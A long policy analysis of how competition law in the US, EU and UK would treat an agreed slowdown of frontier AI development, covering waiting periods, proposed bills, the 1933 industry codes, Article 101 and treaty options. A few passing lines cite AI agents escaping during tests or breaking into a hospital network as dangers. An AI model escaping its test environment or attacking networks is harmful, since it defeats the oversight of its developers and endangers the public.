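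A waiting period delays a lab's research by less than its full length, because the lab can keep using its previous model. If the wait lasts D days, and research with the old model goes at a fraction r of its speed with the new one, the lab loses D × (1 − r) days. If the new model would make research 10% faster, r is about 0.91 and the lab loses about 8 days in a 90-day wait. If it would double the speed, r is 0.5 and the lab loses 45 days. The rule therefore slows a lab most when each model most speeds up work on the next one, which is when Amodei thinks a limit matters most.

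Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic took these steps unilaterally, so Section 1 does not apply.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing to 85. Häggström assumes six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to about 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment. But the labs lose that much time only if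 the old models are useless for research. If r is 0.5, they lose half as much.

Anthropic recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but accepts 14 for itself. The two-lab game offers a possible explanation, since a lab loses ground by waiting only if its rivals don't wait too. Outsiders still have little evidence that Anthropic would welcome the longer wait once it became law.

Enforcement would be difficult because Anthropic's rule lets safety researchers use the new model immediately, and much of what they learn could also make models more capable. Somebody would have to read the access logs and decide whether the model was being used for safety or capabilities research. Embedded evaluators could read the logs, but a company facing a fine would want a public authority to decide.

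### Other proposals for a duty

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

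Amodei's November principles are stricter on all three points. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that federal law should mainly set a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wants labs to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules. He may have changed his mind after the backlash, or the draft may have contained what Anthropic thought Congress would pass. The text of a new bill would settle this better than another essay would.

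In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to put them through a federal evaluation programme before release. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. Over 90 days the minimum would be $90 million, or 4.5% of the cost of a $2 billion model, so a lab in a close race might pay the fine rather than comply.

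Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on building data centres for AI. A moratorium is easier to verify than a limit on training because data centres are hard to hide. But labs could keep training in the data centres they already have, and better algorithms would let them do more with the same chips. The moratorium would also hold back AI unrelated to the frontier.

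| Proposal | Permission or duty | Would it cover a slowdown? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's narrow waiver | Permission | No, only information sharing | A request that nobody has granted |
| Schiff–Banks bill | Permission | Yes, as well as information sharing | Introduced; not passed |
| Amodei's five principles | Duty | Yes | An outline, not yet a bill |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Duty | Only by blocking individual models | Anthropic promised to revise it |
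| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Duty | Indirectly, by holding models back for evaluation | Introduced; not passed |
| Sanders's moratorium | Duty | Indirectly, by limiting new data centres | Not law |

### The argument over an exemption

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill, makes the fullest case for it. The article quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that the forum's members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. His testimony is more specific than the labs' general complaints about uncertainty, although he speaks for the companies that would benefit.

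Just Security also gives two examples of delays that would need an agreement among labs. The government asks labs for a voluntary 30-day review before they release a frontier model. If several labs were willing to allow 90 days, each might still not offer it for fear that the others would release first. If American labs want to keep a new hacking ability from Chinese developers for a few months, they must all restrict access, because a Chinese lab needs only one model to copy. Both delays are narrower than a general slowdown. If Congress found the examples convincing, it could write an exemption for them alone, or require the 90-day review by law.

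The administration has been hostile. On 15 September Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said of the companies' request for both regulation and an exemption that "all of my alarm bells go off". He stressed that this was his personal opinion and that the President would set AI policy. Two Republican senators reacted to the idea the same day. Mark (2026) reposted the news in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*, under a headline that included the words "Are you freaking nuts".

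Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce polled in November also opposed a formal exemption, usually because they thought existing law, with some guidance from the agencies, was enough. One expert thought history showed Congress was unlikely to write a coherent exemption. Another preferred guidance because an agency can easily amend or withdraw it.

The poll is less decisive than it looks, because the Chamber offered "an exemption or guidance" as a single option and some experts had to explain that they wanted only one of them. Guidance also cannot stop a customer or a state from suing, and it is easy to withdraw, which is a drawback for a lab that must plan a training run. One of the experts who rejected an exemption in effect argued for a legal duty, wanting regulation before release because the major developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives.

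### The incumbency argument

Ferguson's suspicion rests on an economic argument. A cartel that restricts output raises profits for companies outside it, so newcomers enter the market and undercut it. Regulation that newcomers cannot afford keeps them out, and an antitrust exemption lets the companies already inside agree to compete less. Together, the two would let those companies restrict output with little risk of being undercut. Ferguson said that the companies wanted barriers that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge", and an administration official made the same accusation by calling the exemption request "moat-digging".

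An honest slowdown needs the same two things, which is a problem for the argument. If a newcomer can race while the leading labs hold back, the danger remains and the leaders have given up their position for nothing. A legislator can therefore judge whether the labs want safety or profits from the terms of the request, but not from its form.

Some of Amodei's terms do not look like protection from competition. His rules would spare start-ups with weaker models. The waiting period would most affect whichever lab had just advanced the frontier, giving its rivals time to catch up. A company seeking protection would also probably not ask to remain liable for the harm it causes, or invite 50 states to add stricter rules.

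These replies have limits. A start-up would escape the rules only until it became good enough to threaten the leaders, and would then need auditors, evaluators and a licensed test all at once. The leaders could also save a lot of money if the law slowed them all equally. The October draft, which would have overridden some state laws, looks more like what Ferguson fears than the November essay does.

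Legislators can avoid the most suspicious combination by imposing a duty to slow down without an antitrust exemption. If the law requires every lab to wait 60 days, the labs don't need to agree among themselves to wait. An exemption is easier to justify when Congress cannot agree on a duty, or when labs need to react to a new danger faster than an agency can write a rule.

### The codes of 1933

Congress once let most American industries coordinate, as the labs now want to do. The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 provided the antitrust immunity that the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* never obtained. Trade associations wrote "codes of fair competition" for their industries, and once the President had approved a code, a company that broke it could be fined even if it had never agreed to it. The Act was meant to stop wages and prices from falling in the Depression.

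Every code had to set minimum wages and maximum hours, and many also restricted competition. Some banned sales below cost or made companies announce price changes to their rivals in advance. The cotton mills limited each machine to two 40-hour shifts a week. In 1934 New Jersey, which had passed its own law to enforce such codes, jailed a tailor named Jacob Maged for pressing a suit for 35 cents when the code required 40.

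The Act's safeguards required an association to be open to new members and represent its industry, and barred codes that promoted monopoly or oppressed small companies. But officials approved more than 550 codes in under two years and depended on the industries for information. A review board led by the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported in 1934 that large companies had dominated the writing of many codes.

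Economists have since measured some of the effects. Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth (2013), in *Cementing the Case for Collusion under the National Recovery Administration*, found that before the code, a cement plant charged less if its nearest neighbour had lower costs, as expected under competition. Under the code, that link disappeared. Cole and Ohanian (2004), in *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*, estimated that policies that let industries collude while raising wages explain about 60% of the gap between output and its trend from 1934 to 1939.

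The 60% is a model estimate that includes the effect of higher wages and of labour policies that outlived the codes. *Was the New Deal Contractionary?* (Eggertsson 2012) argued that the codes helped the recovery because people stopped expecting prices to fall. The cement study covers only one industry, but it is better evidence on agreements between competitors because it compares plants directly.

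Many codes were also hard to sustain. Alexander (1997), in *Failed Cooperation in Heterogeneous Industries under the National Recovery Administration*, found that companies with different costs wanted different rules, and that companies that disliked a code often ignored it. AI labs would disagree in similar ways. A cap on training compute would suit a lab with efficient algorithms, and a wait between models would suit a lab that was behind.

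The codes ended in May 1935, three weeks before the Act was due to expire. In *Schechter Poultry v. United States*, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the convictions of a Brooklyn poultry business for breaking the live poultry code. The Court held that Congress had given the President almost no standard for deciding what a code could contain, and had regulated trade within a single state. Judges now allow Congress much more freedom on both points. A private body may help an agency as long as the agency makes the decisions, as the Court confirmed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A law that enforced whatever limit the labs' own standards authority chose would still invite a challenge.

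The comparison is imperfect because the codes were meant to raise prices, whereas higher prices would be a side effect of an AI slowdown. But the 1933 safeguards resemble those legislators would write today, and those safeguards failed largely because the companies wrote the rules and nobody independent had time to check the rules.

### Terms for a careful statute

A statute would need the following terms, whether it permitted a slowdown or required one.

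| Term | What it could require | Abuse it prevents | How the abuse would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A failed test or serious incident starts the slowdown | Labs slow down when business is bad | Slowdowns begin after weak sales, with no failed test |
| Scope | The limit covers only named activities above a threshold | A safety limit spreads to ordinary products | Labs delay cheap or weak models |
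| Adjudicator | A public agency approves the limit, and courts can review it | The leading labs choose a limit that suits them | The limit keeps matching one lab's existing plans |
| Verification | Outsiders inspect computing records and access logs | A lab races in secret while its rivals wait | A lab's electricity use exceeds what its reported training needs |
| Open entry | Every developer gets the same tests, deadlines and appeals | The leaders shut out newcomers | Newcomers wait longer than leaders for the same approval |
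| Ban on commercial coordination | Labs may not discuss prices, customers or unrelated products | Labs use safety meetings to fix prices | Prices of older models rise together after meetings |
| Public record | The agency publishes each limit and the reasons for it | Labs make a deal that nobody can challenge | Notices are vague, or redactions hide commercial terms |
| End date | The limit expires unless new evidence supports renewal | A temporary limit becomes permanent | Renewals repeat old reasons after the danger has passed |

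The Schiff–Banks bill lists risks that could serve as a trigger and partly bans commercial coordination. It has no adjudicator to approve a limit in advance, no verification, no rule on open entry and no end date. It also keeps the labs' notices from the public, so a customer who noticed that three labs had slowed down might never learn that they had agreed to do so.

Some secrecy is justified, since a notice might describe how a model helps to make a weapon. The agency could publish how long the limit lasts, which companies it covers and the kind of danger involved, and withhold the technical details. Customers would then have enough information to decide whether to sue, and the notice would be of little use to terrorists.

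The signs in the last column can be misleading, because even an honest slowdown reduces competition from new models, so prices of older ones may rise, or fall more slowly, without any conspiracy. An agency would learn more from products the limit doesn't cover. If labs also delayed a transcription tool that no test had flagged, for example, safety would be a poor explanation for the delay.

An end date is the simplest term to write into an exemption and the easiest to weaken, because the companies that benefit will lobby for renewal. Dina Kallay (2025), a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in a speech on airlines and antitrust immunities that government intervention can have an enormous effect on competition. Congress set its 2015 cybersecurity exemption to expire after just under ten years. For frontier AI, where Amodei counts the danger in months, a one-year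 limit would be more sensible, after which the labs should have to prove again that they need the exemption.

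## European, British and cross-border limits

An exemption from Congress or a section 708 agreement would protect the labs only from American law. The labs sell their models abroad, and many countries apply their competition law to any agreement that affects their markets, wherever the companies made it.

A US antitrust exemption that permits coordination without requiring it does not protect companies from EU competition law. In the 1980s, the European Commission, which enforces that law, pursued American wood pulp producers for coordinating prices, even though the Webb-Pomerene Act exempted the association through which they sold to Europe from US antitrust law. The producers argued that the Commission was interfering with American policy. In *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument because the Act allowed export cartels but did not require them.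 In *Intel v Commission* (2017), the Court confirmed that EU law also covers conduct abroad with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. A slowdown agreed in San Francisco would probably qualify, since European customers would wait longer for the same models.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, add that private claims can be far larger than the fine, citing a British claim against Mastercard for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers. That case later settled for £200 million, so companies can end up paying far less than is claimed. Hua and Belfield also say that other regulators follow the EU's lead, as South Korea did in 2005 after the Commission's decision against Microsoft.

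### Article 101 and concerted practice

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreed slowdown fits that description almost exactly. In the diesel case, the Commission fined carmakers for limiting technical development.

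The Commission does not have to prove that an agreement had any effect if the agreement is harmful enough by its nature. Ireland's main beef processors planned to cut their capacity by about a quarter, and the companies that stayed would pay the others to leave. A government task force had backed the idea. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), the Court of Justice held that the plan's object was to restrict competition, even though the processors wanted to rescue a struggling industry. Their reasons could count only under the exemption in Article 101(3).

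Article 101 also covers concerted practices, meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement but knowingly replaces the risks of competition with cooperation. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), five mobile phone companies met once and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. The Court held that a single meeting could be enough for a concerted practice. If competitors exchange information of that kind and stay in the market, courts presume that they used it, and the companies must prove otherwise.

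The private talks between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are riskier in Europe than in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist* must show that the labs committed themselves to a common scheme. The European Commission could build a case without showing such a commitment, for example if one lab had told the others when it planned its next large training run. It would have little basis for a case if the labs only compared test methods.

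Companies may still watch their rivals and adapt. In 1993, the Court annulled most of the findings against the wood pulp producers, who had announced their prices every quarter. It held that parallel prices proved coordination only if there was no other plausible explanation, and found that customers had their own reasons for wanting the announcements.

### Container Shipping

The Commission's 2016 *Container Shipping* case concerned only public announcements. Fourteen shipping lines had regularly announced price increases on their websites and in the press, usually three to five weeks ahead. Each announcement gave the route, the date and the increase in dollars per container, but not the full price. Other lines then often announced similar increases for similar dates, and some lines postponed or changed the increases they had announced.

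The Commission worried that the lines were testing each other's intentions at little risk. Competitors could respond to an announced increase even though customers could not plan around it, because it might never happen. The lines denied breaking the law, and the Commission neither fined them nor found an infringement. Instead, it accepted commitments that applied for three years from December 2016. The lines would stop announcing only the size of an increase. Any price they published had to include the main charges, be binding as a maximum and appear no more than 31 days before it took effect.

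A promise to "pace the frontier" resembles those bare increases, because customers cannot plan around it and the lab can drop it at any time. The remedy required the shipping lines to make their announcements more precise by adding details that customers could use, so it conflicts less than it seems to with the American advice to avoid dates and details. A lab gives customers useful information if it tells them in February that a model due in March will arrive in May.

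In its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the Commission generally treats one company's genuinely public statement as lawful, but it may conclude otherwise if competitors respond with their own announcements. That is roughly what happened on 12 September, although the replies contained much less than the shipping lines' announcements did.

### A six-month pause under Article 101(3)

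American judges refused to consider safety in the engineers' case. European law is more open to such arguments, because Article 101(3) can exempt even an agreement whose object is to restrict competition. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed that for six months none of them would train a model more capable than its current best, they would have to prove that their agreement met all four of the article's conditions.

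The agreement must first improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. A pause seems to do the opposite, and Felstead quotes an EU regulation on joint research that lists "a quicker launch" of products among the benefits consumers can expect. But the Commission accepted a limit on output in 1999, when it exempted an agreement by the makers of nearly all washing machines sold in Europe to stop producing and importing the least efficient ones. The labs could argue that safer models are also better models. They would need evidence that six months of alignment research would make a difference, and a commitment to do that research.

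Consumers must also receive a fair share of the benefit, enough to make up for what they lose. Amodei thinks a swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If $60 billion of that fell on the labs' European customers, and the pause cost those customers $600 million in delayed improvements, the pause would have to reduce the chance of the disaster by at least one percentage point, a change nobody can yet measure reliably.

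The Commission estimated that the washing machine makers' agreement would bring benefits to society worth more than seven times the extra cost of efficient machines, and that buyers would also recover that cost through lower bills. A plan by Dutch power companies to close five old coal plants early failed a similar comparison of costs and benefits in 2013. The Dutch competition authority estimated that customers would pay about €75 million a year more for electricity and gain about €30 million a year, mostly from cleaner air.

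The third condition, that every restriction must be indispensable, is probably the hardest for a six-month pause to meet. The labs would have to justify the six-month length and explain why a lab must stop even when its own models have passed every test. They can argue that a lab that stops alone would lose ground, and the Commission accepts that companies sometimes need to cooperate because the first to act would suffer. But the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so the labs could not call an agreement indispensable for doing that.

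Finally, the agreement must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. The three labs would still compete on price and service, and Meta, SpaceXAI, the French company Mistral and Chinese developers could keep training. A pause is more likely to work if more rivals join, but their joining also weakens this defence. The Commission can tolerate a temporary loss of competition if the market recovers, but a six-month pause could permanently change how the labs rank.

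The pause would therefore probably fail. A 30-day halt for models that failed a common test would have a better chance, because the labs could tie it to a specific danger and explain its length.

### Standards, sustainability and safety

The Horizontal Guidelines offer more certainty for standards. An agreement on a standard normally does not restrict competition if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. A shared test for escaping agents could meet those conditions. The planned standards authority would have difficulty meeting the first if it excluded Meta and open-source developers.

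A separate chapter on sustainability agreements includes a "soft safe harbour", under which the Commission is unlikely to object to a common sustainability standard that meets certain conditions. Companies must be free to stay out or to exceed the standard, and may share only the sensitive information they need for it. The standard must also not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the participants together have no more than 20% of the market.

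Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that this safe harbour covers only sustainability. The labs could stretch that term to cover a slowdown, since the Commission's definition includes human rights and resilient infrastructure, and an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network threatens both. But a slowdown would still fail the last requirement, because customers would get worse models than under competition and the leading labs' combined market share is presumably far above 20%.

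The labs could more easily borrow the chapter's reasoning about who benefits. The Commission can count a benefit to society if the product's buyers make up a large enough share of the people who receive it. For instance, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. Many people who use a chatbot also have computers that a botnet could take over, so buyers and beneficiaries may overlap more for AI than for most products.

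Hua and Belfield also want to make cooperation lawful, in their case under EU law. They examine fourteen forms of it, including information exchange, standards and promises to help a rival that is close to building transformative AI. They conclude that carefully structured cooperation should not raise serious competition concerns. Labs can design an arrangement to fall outside Article 101(1), or rely on the exemption. They do not weigh the benefits of competition law for AI governance against its drawbacks, and they wrote in 2021, before any leading lab had proposed a common limit on the rate of progress.

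One of their reasons for optimism is that AI companies compete on responsible development. That competition could also lead the Commission to object to a common safety rule, as it objected to the carmakers' agreement.

### What the Commission has said about pacing

A lab would have trouble getting certainty from the European Commission before acting. As Constantin notes, the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and companies now have to assess their own agreements. The Commission can still send an informal letter, as it did in April 2020 for makers of generic medicines who wanted to cooperate on supplying hospitals during the pandemic. But such a letter does not bind courts, and that one helped companies produce more. The Commission is now revising the regulation that governs enforcement, so legislators could restore a power to grant exemptions.

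On 16 September 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she would invite the main labs to discuss how "we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). She gave no date and named no companies (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, 2026).

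The next day Teresa Ribera, the EU competition commissioner, spoke at an antitrust conference in New York. Law360 summarised her position as saying that competition in AI reduces the risk. In the extract the Commission published, she called antitrust enforcement "our first line of defence in keeping markets open and contestable". She is unlikely to defer to Washington. *EU antitrust chief uses US visit to warn against power politics* (Hirst and Crofts, 2026) described her in April as determined to apply the EU's technology rules to American companies.

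The two speeches do not strictly contradict each other, because the Commission can support pacing through regulation and still prosecute a private agreement. A lab would be unwise to treat von der Leyen's invitation as permission, since official support did not shield the Irish beef processors' agreement from competition law.

Von der Leyen's speech also drew criticism from people who want stricter rules. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute, who disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed her directness but thought Brussels still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems.

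The Commission can act on a dangerous model without an agreement among labs. Constantin (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what Amodei wanted became law in Europe in August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine one that refuses. These powers cover models offered in the EU, but they do not let the Commission set the pace of training in California.

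European developers may well complain about a private slowdown. Mistral and others have accused their American rivals of using safety to entrench their dominance, as Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026) reported in *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*. If only the leaders slowed down, Mistral would have time to catch up, so its accusation makes more sense if the leaders' rules also bound Mistral, or if the leaders planned to slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead.

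### British guidance and exclusion orders

Since leaving the EU, Britain has enforced the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998, which is its own version of Article 101 and has much the same exemption. A 2024 statute extended the prohibition to agreements carried out abroad that are likely to have substantial effects in the UK.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act, published guidance on environmental agreements in October 2023. For most of these agreements, the CMA counts only benefits to customers in the affected market, but for those that fight climate change it counts benefits to everyone in the UK, because the danger is exceptional and affects everyone. Companies can discuss a plan with the CMA before they start. If the CMA raises no objection and they have disclosed everything relevant, it does not expect to fine them later.

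The guidance does not cover AI, but the CMA could write similar guidance for agreements that reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. This would make it easier to show that the labs' own customers gain enough. The labs would still have to show that the pause was indispensable and left enough competition, and customers could still sue.

A British minister has a stronger power, which neither the Commission nor an American agency has. Under Schedule 3 of the Act, the Secretary of State can exclude an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The order can even apply to what companies have already done. Ministers have used the power for

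- the repair of warships, complex weapons and nuclear submarines, between 2006 and 2008;
- emergency fuel supplies, in 2012;
- groceries, health services, ferries to the Isle of Wight and dairy products, during the pandemic in 2020;
- carbon dioxide supplies, in 2021.

Most of these orders were meant to maintain supplies. The closest precedent for a slowdown is the dairy order, which let the industry cooperate on temporarily reducing production when cafés and restaurants closed and farmers had milk that nobody would buy. But that order was meant to prevent waste, and customers lost little. Excluding an AI slowdown from competition law would mean customers giving up products they wanted.

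An exclusion order could take effect within days, but it would apply only under British law. A lab that relied on it could still face legal action from the European Commission, American plaintiffs and any other country whose customers had to wait.

### When a government's order excuses a company

Labs that separately obey a US order to slow down have not made an agreement with each other, so they need no special defence under EU or UK competition law. The difficulty arises when one government wants competitors to coordinate and another country's law forbids it.

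American courts can excuse a company if a foreign government compelled it to restrict competition. In *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), a federal court in Delaware accepted this defence from oil companies that had refused to supply a refiner because Venezuela had forbidden the sales. Permission from a foreign government is not enough. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London reinsurers had followed British law, but the Supreme Court let the case against them continue because they could have obeyed both countries' laws.

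The closest case to a government-ordered slowdown concerned vitamin C. American buyers accused Chinese manufacturers of agreeing on prices and limiting exports, and won a judgment of about $147 million. China's commerce ministry had told the court that Chinese law required the coordination. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that American judges should consider such a statement respectfully but need not accept it. In 2021 an appeals court accepted the ministry's statement after its own examination of Chinese law, and dismissed the case. The manufacturers won only after sixteen years of litigation, so a lab has good reason to get any order in precise written terms.

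In the EU, companies have a defence if national law required their conduct or left them no room to compete, as the Court of Justice explained in *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997). It's less clear whether an order from a government outside the EU would give them the same defence. The British exclusion for legal requirements covers only requirements in British law, so an American order to coordinate would not qualify.

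The White House accord would not excuse anyone, because it does not compel the labs to do anything.

### What a treaty could authorise

Governments have solved the cross-border problem before. After the oil crisis of 1973, industrial countries set up the International Energy Agency and agreed to share oil in an emergency. The plan required competing oil companies to exchange information about their supplies. Congress gave the American companies an antitrust defence in 1975, and the European Commission granted an exemption in 1983. The treaty set out the purpose of the exchange, but each authority still had to permit it under its own law. The Commission can no longer grant that kind of exemption.

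The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better model for a limit on output. Member countries agreed to reduce their production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and each then imposed limits on its own companies, so manufacturers did not need to agree on anything with each other. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

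A binding AI treaty could help even if some governments were slow to implement it. Under the Horizontal Guidelines, companies may agree to comply with sufficiently precise requirements of a binding treaty, such as a ban on child labour, that a state has not fully enforced. A treaty that prohibited training above a stated level might qualify, but one that asked labs to develop AI responsibly would be too vague. British ministers can also exclude an agreement from the Act to avoid a conflict with an international obligation. In the US, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and courts often will not apply it until Congress passes an implementing statute.

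The "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek during its G20 presidency in 2027, is likely to be a weaker instrument. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

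None of those subjects is a limit on the pace of development. G20 leaders usually issue non-binding political declarations. A declaration could not authorise an agreement between labs in any of these legal systems, but it could give a British minister a stronger reason to make an exclusion order, or lead governments to write similar duties into their own laws. One advantage over Amodei's coordination among democracies is that the G20 includes China.

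EU leaders are moving slowly too. At a meeting in Dublin in November, António Costa, who chairs their summits, stressed supervision and international cooperation and said the EU would return to the subject in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

### Chinese labs and the American lead

Amodei would limit any slowdown to what the democracies' lead over China allows, so the American labs could delay progress only by as much as their lead, however much they slowed down. If the best Chinese lab is six months behind and keeps its present speed, American labs working at three-quarters of their speed would lose their lead after 24 months, having delayed their own progress by six months. At half speed, they would lose it after 12 months, with the same six-month delay. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so a six-month lead would not be enough.

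The size of democracies' AI lead over China depends on whether one measures computing power or the capability of models. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and must keep it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, an analysis cited in the paper puts the computing capacity of Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Chinese labs remain close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes partly to smuggled chips and the use of American chips in foreign data centres.

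Chinese labs may slow down when American ones do, if they learn partly by copying American models. If half of any American slowdown carried over to China, American labs with a six-month lead could delay for twelve months before losing it. Stricter export controls could also lengthen the lead, but they would make it harder to persuade China to cooperate.

Amodei's other answer is a deal with China. He compares a speed limit on self-improving AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. ABC News reported his argument that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". This is persuasive only if each side can verify that the other is complying.

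Some critics question Amodei's starting point. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks on the scale he describes require a United Nations process, with a body that can certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. Such a body would be more legitimate than a group of rich countries, but it probably could not be ready within the six to twelve months that Amodei fears. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that whichever country first builds roughly human-level AI wins. If that belief is wrong, the democracies can safely lose some of their lead, and Amodei's limit is too strict.

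Chinese competition would help the labs' defence on the fourth condition of Article 101(3), because customers could turn to Chinese models during a pause, but it would make the first two conditions harder to meet. The Dutch authority gave the power companies no credit for lower carbon emissions, because other European companies could use the spare emission permits. A judge could similarly decide that a pause would bring little safety if a Chinese lab built the same dangerous model a few months later. The labs would have a good answer for dangers from their own unreleased models, such as agents escaping during a test, because a pause would reduce those whatever China does.

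The labs would not help their case before the European Commission by arguing that their slowdown preserved the American lead. That may be a good reason for a US official to approve the slowdown, but it does not benefit European customers, and Mistral could quote the argument as evidence that the leading labs meant to stay ahead.
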